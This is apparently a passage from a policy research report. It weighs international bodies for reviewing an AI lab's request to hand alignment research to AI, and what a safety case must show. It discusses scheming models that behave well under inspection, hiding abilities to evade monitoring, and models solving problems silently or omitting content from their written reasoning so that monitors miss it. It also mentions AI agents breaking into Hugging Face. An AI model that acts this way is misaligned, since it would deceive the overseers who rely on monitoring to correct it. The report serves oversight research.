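- Krawec rates a database of public information as highly feasible. The IAEA's own version searches the web for nuclear news and papers, refreshes twice a day and has analysts confirm or discard what it finds. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission from any government or lab.
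- Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, and more often. Labs already publish some safety information with new models, and could add incident reports and the detailed results of attempts to make a model misbehave. But they could also stop whenever they liked.
- A physical inventory gets a low rating. The AI version would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory and networking equipment. It would need a central authority with the power to demand the list, and none exists.

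These ratings measure how easily someone could adopt a tool today, not how much it would reveal about a handoff. The database is easy to build because it uses only public information, but a lab could hand over its alignment research without making any of it public. The inventory rates poorly mostly because no institution exists to receive it. A review body with the right powers would remove that obstacle, so the low rating is a weak reason for it to leave inventories out. Many of the agency's other tools depend on measuring nuclear material, and those are presumably the hardest to adapt.

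The imaginary request would start with the US government, because the IAEA deals with states. The government would declare the lab's data centres, the model that would do the research, and the experiments that people would still review. Inspectors would visit and count the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as possible now, although they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

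Inspectors could also compare the computing a lab has available with the computing it can account for. Suppose the lab's machines could supply 10 million chip-hours in a month and the lab could account for 9.2 million. The other 800,000 might be idle time, bad record-keeping or undeclared research. Comparing the experiments the AI ran with the ones people reviewed could similarly expose an unannounced handoff already under way.

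The inspectors might be able to certify that the lab had described its arrangements accurately, but they would not know whether the model was scheming.

### How far does the nuclear analogy go?

The IAEA checks whether anyone has diverted material that it can count, whereas a handoff reviewer has to judge whether an argument is sound. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes the difficulty to measurement, because inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, but AI capabilities have no equivalent. An "IAEA for AI" that ignored this would copy "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that interpretability methods, which try to work out what is happening inside a neural network, do not yet produce evidence that all AI experts would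 accept as conclusive.

Scheming widens the difference between inspecting uranium and inspecting AI models, because a scheming model might behave well in response to the inspection itself, whereas an inspector's presence doesn't change how much uranium weighs.

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) concluded that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI. They argued that nuclear weapons need particular materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that a country that cannot get these materials cannot build the weapon. The materials also have measurable signatures, so inspectors can find tiny traces of them. AI, they said, is mostly software, has uses throughout society and would be hard to contain, especially when developers release models openly. They preferred to learn from drug regulators,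 which release products in stages, and from the IPCC.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replied that training a model is a physical process, even if the trained model may be intangible. Frontier training needs huge amounts of electricity and huge numbers of scarce chips. Belfield estimated that, if trends continued, one training run in 2030 could use five gigawatts and tens of millions of chips of the kind that was standard when he wrote. The supply chain is also unusually concentrated. Each nuclear-related good under export control is made by between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many of the steps in making advanced AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies. Belfield therefore compares training a model to enriching uranium, which inspectors can monitor while it happens.

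Afina and Lewis make the stronger argument for a handoff. Belfield is persuasive about training runs, but by the time a lab asks to hand over its research, the training is finished. Inspectors could establish exactly how much electricity the training had used and still learn almost nothing about whether the model's research could be trusted. Tracking computing power would still help them estimate how much research the AI could do and look for undeclared work. It would help less if better algorithms let labs train capable models with less computing power, and Belfield accepts that this would weaken his proposals.

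Afina and Lewis's other main objection, that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential or catastrophic risk from AI, has held up less well. Belfield answered that testing advanced models would produce evidence about the risks. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents has since provided some evidence about loss of control, but not evidence that AI threatens human survival.

An analogy can also be useful where it fails. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Many used nuclear history in ways that do not depend on a close resemblance between the two fields, such as warning about approaches that failed. Hatz argues that discovering that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a lesson.

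For this purpose, the part of the nuclear system that decides whether a reactor is safe to run may be a better model than the part that counts material, which people have been copying. Belfield mentions that companies need safety cases to build and operate nuclear power plants, so the nuclear industry has experience of judging arguments. That experience is mostly in national regulators, while the IAEA sets standards and offers advice. LawAI reports a similar suggestion by Stewart, who doubts that anyone can safeguard AI as the IAEA safeguards nuclear material. Stewart sees more promise in the agency's advisory missions on physical protection, in which outside experts assess how well prepared a country's regulation is.

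A request to hand alignment research to AI is more like an application to run a reactor than an inventory of uranium. The comparison is limited, though, because reactor regulators can draw on well-understood physics and decades of operating records, while there is no record of past handoffs to learn from.

The IAEA also acquired its powers slowly. LawAI dates the agency's first safeguards document to 1961, its central role in non-proliferation to the 1968 treaty, and its stronger inspection powers to the 1997 Additional Protocol. The protocol is still voluntary, so the states of most concern can refuse the most intrusive inspections. A handoff review body would be useless if it took 40 years to gain its full powers.

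### A shared laboratory

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets European countries share the cost of machines that few of them could justify building alone, with richer member states paying more. Physicists from many countries work on the same accelerators and experiments. CERN's founding convention rules out work for military purposes and commits it to making its results generally available.

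Ho and colleagues modelled their AI Safety Project on CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would have its own engineers and a great deal of computing power, and would get models through agreements with leading developers. They intended it for safety research in general, but the same staff could review a handoff.

In that case, the lab would send its safety case to the shared laboratory, whose scientists would identify the experiments that the argument most depends on and repeat them with their own code under varied conditions. They could check, for example, whether a method carries over to larger models, which was the weakness in the work that Anthropic's AI agents did on supervising stronger models. Repeating a study that small need not be expensive. Experiments that require training a frontier model from scratch would cost far more, and the laboratory would probably have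 to settle for smaller versions.

The scientists could also write tests that the lab had never seen, though this would be harder to reconcile with CERN's openness. If they published the tests, the questions could end up in later models' training data, or the lab could train its model to pass them. They might publish their methods and results but keep each set of questions secret until they had replaced it.

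New experiments could reveal mistakes that another reading of the lab's documents would miss. Outsiders who repeated the work could catch errors that copies of one model share, as long as they did not use the same model to do it.

But a shared laboratory has no right to inspect anyone. CERN doesn't need one, because it produces the particle collisions it studies in its own accelerators. A handoff reviewer would depend on a company for the model it was studying. The company could decline to provide the model or withhold awkward results. It could also supply a slightly different version from the one it planned to use, and the scientists might not be able to tell. They would also hear nothing about a company that never applied.

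Access would be difficult even with a cooperative lab. Ho and colleagues worry that researchers could copy a model's weights, imitate it by collecting its outputs, or learn enough about its training to reproduce it. They point out that many tests only require sending the model questions and reading its answers. Interpretability research needs the weights, but it may not need those of the latest and most sensitive models. Studying older models works for general research but works badly for a handoff, because the lab wants to trust its latest model.

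The laboratory would also need people whom the AI companies want to keep. Ho and colleagues fear that a joint project could draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful, and suggest that some could hold positions in both places. This is sensible for a research project, but in a review body it would mean that some of the people judging a company also worked for one.

Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, concludes that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work in practice, because CERN grew out of unusual historical conditions and particle physics is an unusual field. He thinks an IPCC for AI is more feasible. It would need less money and would bring experts together at regular intervals to agree on what AI systems can do and what threats they pose. He may well be right about how to study AI risk in general, but a panel that reports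 at fixed intervals on a whole field could not easily review one lab's confidential request, and the UN already has a scientific panel for that broader work.

Other critics in LawAI's review, Kaushik and Korda, object that AI safety has no single goal for a giant project to pursue, unlike the race to build the atomic bomb. This matters less for a reviewer, since the scientists would have to test the claims in the safety case, not solve alignment. They could then publish a report on which of the lab's results held up, though the lab could ignore it.

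### An auditor of regulators

ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, sets standards and audits whether each country can apply them, but leaves inspecting airlines and licensing pilots to national authorities. Its auditors examine areas such as a country's aviation law, its operating rules, and how its authorities issue licences and resolve safety problems. ICAO can also require a state to answer questions about its oversight. If auditors doubt that a country can properly supervise its airlines, airports or aircraft, they can declare a "Significant Safety Concern".

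When a country fails to meet ICAO standards, other governments decide how to respond. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks for itself whether countries meet the standards, and it can bar the airlines of those that fail from operating in the United States. Countries can also get help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and the country resolved a serious concern.

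*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization on this pattern. It would certify countries rather than companies. Each government would license its own frontier developers and large data centres, and the organisation would check that the country had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The organisation could monitor companies directly if their government asked, which would help countries that cannot afford an expert regulator.

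Under this arrangement, the imaginary lab would take its request to an American regulator, which would read the full safety case, test the model and decide. International auditors would already have checked whether American law covered a handoff inside a company, whether the regulator employed people who could judge the evidence, and whether it could refuse a request. They might also have looked at some past decisions, but they would not have needed to see this model.

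That separation is the main attraction. Trager and colleagues think technical secrets would probably leak if an international body examined the most advanced companies, because inspectors would need to know so much about how the companies develop their systems. Having the home government examine them instead reduces that risk. This arrangement might also be the only one the United States would tolerate, since it has firmly rejected international control.

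It also leaves the most important decision in national hands. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who said that people might have less faith in an elevator if a sign listed the building's owner as its inspector. A government that regards its leading lab as a national asset is in a position similar to the owner's. An audit could show that its regulator had good procedures and well-qualified staff, but could not easily show that the regulator had resisted political pressure on a particular day.

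There is also nothing to audit yet, since the United States has no regulator that approves handoffs and no standard for such a regulator to apply. ICAO audits nearly every country and can compare them. But only a few countries have frontier labs, so auditors of handoffs would have few examples of good practice and might struggle to spot bad practice.

The penalty for failing an audit would work less well for a handoff than it does for aviation. A country can refuse to let a foreign airline land, but a lab could hand its research over to AI without sending anything abroad. Countries could ban imports of products the lab developed later, but many would find it painful to give up American AI.

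The proposal also leaves the same gap as the UN panel, because both cover only civilian AI. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack exclude systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes because they expect those to need a different approach.

### The network of national institutes

One advantage the national AI institutes have over the other institutions is that they already test frontier models. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, governments in Europe, Asia, North America and Australia had agreed to link their institutes in a network. Its membership has since changed, but the principle is much the same. The institutes develop methods together, and each state remains responsible for judging its own labs.

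In an early agreement, for example, the British and American institutes undertook to build a common approach to testing, share information and exchange staff. They also planned to test at least one publicly accessible model together. Belfield expected such cooperation to produce standards almost as a by-product. If the institutes agree on the best way to test for a danger and their governments write that method into national rules, they have a standard without founding an agency. He also suggested that the institutes could specialise, with one working on interpretability, say, and another on biological risks.

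The lab would submit its request to CAISI, whose staff would test the model with the network's shared methods and read the safety case. They might ask the UK institute for advice, since Bowkis and colleagues work there. CAISI would send its findings to the lab and the US government, and perhaps a summary to the other institutes.

Of the four models, the network of institutes comes closest to judging the argument for a handoff. The institutes' staff know how frontier models behave and already work with the labs. Governments would also have to concede little, because none would have to admit a foreign inspector. But the other institutes would see only what CAISI chose to share, and the network would have no procedure for resolving disagreements with CAISI's conclusion. China was not among the members that Belfield listed, so a review by the network might do little to reassure Beijing.

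Belfield sees the network as the start of a stronger body, an International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, it would develop standards, monitor and inspect, and promote research and share the benefits. He sets out five phases. First, the institutes would test a new generation of models. Second, they would strengthen their network so they could share data and work together. Third, governments would turn the results into common standards through the series of AI summits. Fourth, monitors would start comparing companies' promises with their actions, and would try out ways of checking computer use remotely without seeing its content. Fifth, inspectors would visit the largest data centres, perhaps examining only a random sample of chips to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

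A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to comply, because members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Belfield thinks a group of US allies is more likely to found the agency than a group that includes China. He expects the process to take years or decades.

Belfield's agency would examine companies and facilities, whereas Trager and colleagues' organisation would examine governments, though he describes the difference as a spectrum. Neither proposal covers a handoff directly, but Belfield's plan for national regulation offers a useful starting point. He suggests companies might have to submit a safety case before a large training run, get comments from independent assessors, and eventually obtain approval. A government could apply the same procedure later, when the lab wants to put the finished model in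 charge of research. That would be a fairly small change to the rules, although the assessors would face a much harder question.

### A combination

None of the four institutions could reach a well-founded decision on the request by itself. The IAEA's methods would establish whether the lab had told the truth about its arrangements. A shared laboratory could check whether the results held up, and aviation-style auditors could judge whether the national regulator was competent. The institutes could assess the argument, but with little protection against national bias.

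The comparison favours a hybrid built around the national institutes. The lab would submit its full safety case to its own national institute. The review body would then ask an institute in another country to examine the same case, and both institutes would write down their conclusions before comparing them. Inspectors would verify the facts both relied on, such as which model the lab planned to use and how much of its work people would check. A shared laboratory, much smaller than CERN, would repeat the few most important experiments and keep a stock of unpublished tests. The review body would publish its conclusion on the safety case's argument separately from the facts and results, and could report that the evidence was inconclusive. Between requests, auditors would visit the national institutes to check whether they were following the agreed methods.

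Two institutes could start by trying a joint review with a willing AI lab, before governments agree on inspections or pay for a laboratory. The trial might show which other parts of the body are worth having.

The hybrid's most obvious weakness is that the lab's own government would control access. If the US government refused to let a foreign institute see the safety case, only an ordinary national review would remain. Ding's research on nuclear safety cooperation, summarised by Hatz, suggests that this is a real danger. Countries that wanted to share the more complex safety technologies needed close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because sharing them risked exposing sensitive information. Evaluating a frontier model is also complex, and the countries with the strongest reasons to want a second opinion are probably the ones the US government trusts least.

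Two institutes could also agree and both be wrong. The network's shared methods make results easier to compare, but any flaw in them could affect every member's results. If both institutes used the same AI model to help read the evidence, their agreement would be even weaker evidence that they were right. The second institute should probably use some methods of its own, though this would make disagreements harder to resolve.

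The hybrid would need experts for the institutes, the shared laboratory and the inspections, all from the small group of people whom the AI labs also want to hire. Governments could start with fewer experts by leaving out the laboratory at first, but then nobody independent would repeat the experiments.

The hardest problem is that the hybrid would be much better at checking facts than at judging the argument that relies on them. Inspectors might confirm 20 statements about chips, staff and procedures while the reviewers remained unsure whether the model was scheming. Politicians and investors could easily read such a report as a pass with one minor reservation, even though the decision depends on whether the model is scheming. Nuclear inspectors and aviation auditors can compare their findings with an agreed standard, but reviewers of a handoff would have none until experts agreed on what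 counts as good evidence that a model is not scheming.

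## What evidence should a lab have to show, and how could reviewers check it?

Experts may take years to agree on that standard, and a lab could ask for a review long before they do. Until then, reviewers can at least insist on a safety case whose weak points are easy to find. The lab would state exactly what it claims, where the claim applies, the arguments for it, the evidence behind each argument, and the findings that would make the lab withdraw it.

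### The claim and its limits

A lab's claim should be specific enough for a test to refute, unlike "Our model is safe enough to do alignment research." For example, the lab could claim that one version of its model can direct alignment research on its immediate successor for six months, on two named computing clusters, while people read summaries and decide whether to release the successor. It would also estimate the chance that this arrangement leads to a catastrophe.

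The lab has to define the task as carefully as it defines the model. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher whose 2025 plan helped inspire the one that Bowkis and colleagues examine, points out that a lab could hand over very different jobs. It could ask an AI to do all the remaining work of making superintelligence safe, or only to build a more capable successor that then takes over. Or it could ask the AI whether the lab should trust it with either job. Even asking for advice hands over the decision if the lab follows advice it cannot check.

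The lab must estimate the chance that the successor is scheming. If the successor will also do alignment research, the lab must also estimate, according to Bowkis and colleagues, whether anyone will be able to assess that research well enough to judge the next model. The lab therefore has to make part of the case for the next handoff when it makes the case for this one.

Clymer would compare the risk of a handoff with the risk of doing the same research under human supervision. Human supervisors leak secrets, make mistakes and stop responding to alarms, so removing them could sometimes reduce the risk. He sets aside the absolute level of risk because it is so hard to assess. This is reasonable for a lab that will build the successor either way, but too lenient for an international body. It leaves out the option of delaying the successor, which people in other countries might prefer. Greenblatt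 concedes that, as time runs out, deferring to AI could become the better choice while still being extremely risky. The lab should therefore compare the handoff with both supervision and delay, and estimate the absolute risk, however roughly.

Reviewers also need to know which models the case covers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of causing a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this conclusion also held for future models within a specified scope. Covering future models saves a lab from writing a new report after every minor update, but it would be riskier in a handoff, because the AI would be helping to produce models that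 differ from the one the reviewers saw. A lab could reasonably rely on the same case after bug fixes, but it should have to submit a new one for each new generation of models.

### Is the AI good enough at the work?

Clymer sets two conditions for a handoff. The AI must match or beat the people it replaces in every ability that matters for the task, and it must be at least as trustworthy as they are.

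The task requires much more than the ability to write code and run experiments. Clymer includes anticipating how things could go wrong and noticing where one's own reasoning might be mistaken. Greenblatt's target is an AI that competes with top human experts in safety research and in judgement, including on confusing questions with little or no empirical feedback. The AI doesn't have to be good at everything at first, because people could, for example, keep making the strategic decisions while it did the rest. A lab should therefore list the abilities the task requires and say whether the AI or a person will supply each one.

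A lab can interview an AI and give it a work trial, as an employer would with a job candidate, and Clymer expects the lab to use the model for several months under aggressive testing. But a new model has no past jobs to look at, so he proposes testing it on past research instead. The lab would remove a period of safety research, such as everything from 2024, from the training data, train a model on what remains, and ask it to make progress on the problems as they stood at the end of 2023. If the model rediscovers many of the results people found that year, and does so much faster, it can probably manage a long project.

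This test is hard to run. Later papers summarise and build on the work from 2024, so the lab would have to remove those as well. The resulting model would know less than the one the lab wants to use, and training it could cost so much that Clymer expects labs to run only a few tests of this kind. Scoring is also difficult, since a model might find something better than what people published. Published research consists mostly of ideas that worked, so reviewers could add projects that people abandoned after a promising start, to see whether the model also gives up on them.

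Some alternatives don't require a new model. Greenblatt suggests using unpublished research, such as some of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's conceptual work, because an AI is unlikely to have seen it in training. Bowkis and colleagues would give an AI the notes, meeting records and code from a finished project and compare the AI's continuation with what the human team did. A review body could collect such projects and use each one only once.

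This condition now looks harder to check than Clymer expected. Clymer thought it would be relatively easy because reviewers only have to watch what the AI can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, which means they succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human that long. The figure doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and METR finds it increasingly hard to measure. A handoff could last months, so reviewers would have to extrapolate a long way from tasks that take a person a few days. They would also have to extrapolate from tasks with checkable answers to work that nobody can check, which is the work a lab most needs to hand off.

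Evaluators and labs may also disagree about how capable a model already is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A review body would want a threshold precise enough that both sides would interpret the same result the same way, and the lab would have to set it before running the tests.

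Reviewers also want the AI to be capable enough for the job but not too capable. Greenblatt would hand over to an AI only slightly above the minimum level needed, because he expects smarter models to be harder to align and more likely to scheme. An AI might also hide some of its abilities. Hiding its research skill would only delay the handoff, but hiding an ability to evade monitoring could lead reviewers to approve a handoff they should have refused. The lab should explain why a weaker model would not be good enough and present separate evidence that its chosen model has no dangerous hidden skills.

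### Would it behave the same way after the handoff?

Clymer calls an AI trustworthy if its behaviour in tests is representative of its later behaviour in every respect that matters for safety. The lab therefore has to show both that the AI behaves well in tests and that this behaviour is representative of how it will behave later.

Clymer's main argument starts from the observation that good behaviour usually carries over to similar situations. If an AI behaved at least as safely as human researchers in tests that closely resemble the job, but then behaved very differently on the job, the most likely explanation would be that someone had deliberately made the tests misleading. An outsider might have tampered with the training data or hijacked the AI, or the AI might have been pretending to be safe. He thinks the lab can trust the AI if it can rule out all of these.

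The argument's weakest assumption is that the tests resemble the job. A handoff could involve the equivalent of years of human research, and no lab will run a test that long. Clymer proposes that the AI systems keep testing one another as the work becomes harder. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push but leaves the bowl after a hard enough one. In the same way, the AI systems would notice and repair small faults but would not recover from large enough ones. Clymer says he doesn't know whether real systems work like this. Reviewers could get some evidence by introducing small faults into some copies of an older model and watching whether the other copies repair the faults or develop them too. Copies that are all alike might develop the same faults, since an argument that corrupts one would probably corrupt the rest.

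A lab can also argue that its safeguards would contain a badly aligned AI, though Clymer regards this as a second layer of defence that will eventually fail as AI improves. He also suggests rewarding AI systems for good conduct, for example by paying them digital currency when they catch another system misbehaving. It is hard to see how a reviewer would confirm that an AI valued the currency.

Greenblatt thinks a reasonable baseline is an AI that handles the situation about as acceptably as a group of relatively virtuous safety researchers would. He does not ask for perfect alignment, but the AI must stay that way through an enormous amount of work, approve of its own values after reflecting on them, and remain open to human correction. He hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which each generation of AI is good enough to make the next one better. He is fairly confident that something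 like it exists, but much less sure how hard it is to reach.

A lab must also rule out scheming, which Greenblatt assumes it has dealt with separately. Even then, he expects behavioural tests to help a lab improve its models but not to give a high level of assurance. The tests would probably go very badly if the lab had only a few months, so a reviewer should ask how long the lab spent on them as well as what it found.

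### Judging the work and judging the worker

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory, for example, can still ask who wrote it and how. Most real evaluation mixes the two. People rely more than they notice on the belief that a human colleague is trying to do honest work. They usually have good reason to believe this of a colleague, but less reason to assume it of an AI.

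After a handoff, people by definition no longer fully check the AI's output. Reviewers should still check what they can, by repeating experiments and reading proofs. For the rest, they would depend on evidence about the process, such as how the AI behaves across many kinds of situation and what interpretability methods show about its internal workings. Carlsmith warns that a scheming AI could distort the behavioural evidence, and perhaps the internal evidence too.

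Reviewers could test the lab's detection methods before trusting them. An outside team would train hidden aims into some copies of an older model, leave other copies unaltered, and ask the lab to identify the altered ones. If the lab found 18 of 20 altered copies and flagged none of the unaltered ones, reviewers would have a measured detection rate of 90%. They should not assume the same rate for a model that is really scheming, because a deliberately planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose during training in a more capable model.

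### How honest research could still mislead

Even if the lab passes all these tests and its AI isn't scheming, the safety assessment the AI produces could still be badly wrong. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this risk to the kind of work involved.

They call a task crisp if it has clear marking criteria, as proving a mathematical result does, and fuzzy if it doesn't. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't write down the rule they use. The danger is in fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Deciding what an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model implies about a much larger one may be such a task, and nobody has a set of correct answers to check those decisions against.

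Alignment research has more of these tasks than research on making AI more capable, because nobody can safely test whether an AI would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance. Researchers instead measure substitutes, such as scores on honesty tests, and then judge what the scores mean. Such judgments can be wrong even when they are widely shared. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light. Experiments and a better theory corrected that mistake, but a mistake in alignment could be exposed by the catastrophe itself.

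Some errors would arise within a single study. For example, an AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Few human researchers would do this, so a human reviewer might not think to look for it. If AI agents also invent the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that tries to score better on it. The agents will produce so much research that reviewers may be tempted to skim, and some of the agents' arguments may rely on concepts that people can't understand.

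Other problems would arise when someone combines the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. Each is correct on its own terms, but all ten assume the same theory of what drives an AI's behaviour. If there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers would then provide no evidence about scheming, the lab cannot use them to justify claiming a one-in-a-million risk. Combining only the most important papers is simpler, but someone has to choose them, and that might well be the AI.

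Human research also contains errors, as Bowkis and colleagues accept, so Clymer's comparison depends on whether AI makes more of them or hides them better. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to expect that it will, but they don't measure how often.

Carlsmith, writing a year earlier, is more hopeful. Automated researchers could begin with experiments that people can check, and use them to learn which methods work for judging harder research. Companies will also want reliable ways to evaluate AI's work in biology and other sciences, and those methods may carry over to alignment research. But he acknowledges that they could arrive too late, and that writing a safety case is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine varied evidence into one estimate of risk. His optimism therefore applies more to individual experiments than to the final risk estimate that a review body would be asked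 to trust.

Greenblatt answers a related worry, that human experts disagree too much for anyone to know what good judgement would look like in an AI. He thinks the judgement of many thoughtful people in the field would be good enough, despite their disagreements, and that an AI could combine several of their approaches. He thinks poor choices among those approaches would slow the research but not ruin it. This is plausible for a long research programme, in which later work can correct earlier work, but it is less reassuring when a lab has to decide on a particular date whether to trust a particular model.

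Another approach is to break a hard judgement into easier ones that people can check, perhaps by having two AI systems debate the points that matter most. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but existing methods don't handle pieces of evidence whose errors are linked. They propose an exercise that a review body could use, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team uses AI to try to find them. Reviewers would learn how many errors the second team missed and get some idea of what kinds they were.

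The argument about combining results is the most convincing part of the paper. Based on it, reviewers should prefer a case that depends on three experiments they can repeat over one that cites 300 they can only sample.

### Ten checkers and one blind spot

Suppose a lab has ten AI checkers read every study in its safety case, and each checker misses a given flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. Linked errors can make that chance much higher.

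Now suppose that none of the ten checkers can detect a particular tenth of the flaws, perhaps because they are copies of one model. If each checker also misses about 22% of the other flaws, it still misses 30% overall. But about one flaw in ten now gets past all ten checkers, roughly 17,000 times as many as when their misses were independent.

| Number of checkers | Flaws that all miss, if independent | Flaws that all miss, with a shared blind spot |
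|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10% |

The lab has to report how often its checkers fail together, because a reviewer who tested them one at a time could not tell whether they share a blind spot. Suppose a lab uses many checkers, and each catches 70% of planted flaws. In 100 studies with one planted flaw each, checkers that fail independently would almost certainly catch every flaw between them, while checkers that all miss the same tenth of flaws would let about ten through.

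Adding more copies of the same checker also helps very little. Going from three copies to ten reduces the share of flaws missed only from 11% to 10%. Adding one different kind of checker, such as a human specialist or an unrelated model, would reduce it to about 5% if that checker caught half of the flaws that the copies can't catch.

If each of 300 planted flaws is caught by at least one checker, reviewers can be about 95% confident that the checkers' shared blind spot covers less than 1% of flaws of that kind. But people can plant only the flaws they think of, so the test could miss a blind spot they share with the AI, which may be the worst one.

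### The nearest real exercise

Nobody has reviewed a safety case for a handoff, but METR has reviewed a related one. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued from eight claims that misalignment in its models posed little risk. It claimed, for example, that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the faults it knew about. It also listed limitations, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

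One step in the report resembles the problem of the ten papers. Anthropic concludes that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence drawn from earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Each line supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger conclusion if they could fail for different reasons, but more than one could fail at once if models recognised tests and behaved better in them. Anthropic also had Claude, its own AI, review the assessment. This may have caught mistakes, but Claude could share blind spots with the models under review.

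In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

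The argument would be hard to reuse for a handoff. A lab would hand over its alignment research only to a very capable model, so it could not use the reason that METR found most persuasive. It would have to rely on its evidence about alignment and safeguards, which METR found much weaker.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review, but it made no redactions. After Anthropic's feedback, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology, without changing its conclusions. Even with this limited access, METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

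A review body could copy several practices from METR's earlier reviews. In March, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on both the redactions and the argument. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's case on automated research. METR had found the original case inadequate, and the updated review took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. A review body could do the same, which would give a lab the chance to fix its case and let the public see what had needed fixing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Reviewing several labs together makes it easier to notice when one leaves out a test that the others ran.

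Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one. Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, even a powerful and independent reviewer. She wants outsiders to spend less effort auditing safety cases and more producing evidence, as much of it as possible in public, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

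Cotra is probably right about the present state of the field. If so, a review body that only read submissions would mostly be grading the labs' writing. A precise safety case would still give outside researchers something definite to test. She also offers a good standard for the reviewers' own reports, which is that a careful reader should be able to disagree with them. Labs will insist on keeping some evidence secret, whatever access reviewers get, but the body could publish its methods and explain how much its conclusion depended on that evidence.

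### Evidence that is getting weaker

Much of the evidence in present safety cases comes from monitoring. Commonly, one AI monitors another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2026), defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, call monitorability "a core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases.

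*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew partly on 25 expert interviews to assess how this kind of oversight might erode. By December, AISI had results from its own tests of new models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

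AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much models can work out without writing down their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested could only solve problems that would take about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings. This suggests that a monitor could miss longer chains of thought than before, although silently planning sabotage is a different task from silently solving a mathematics problem.

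Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when AISI told them to. They still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words, and the test does not measure how often they would do it without being told to.

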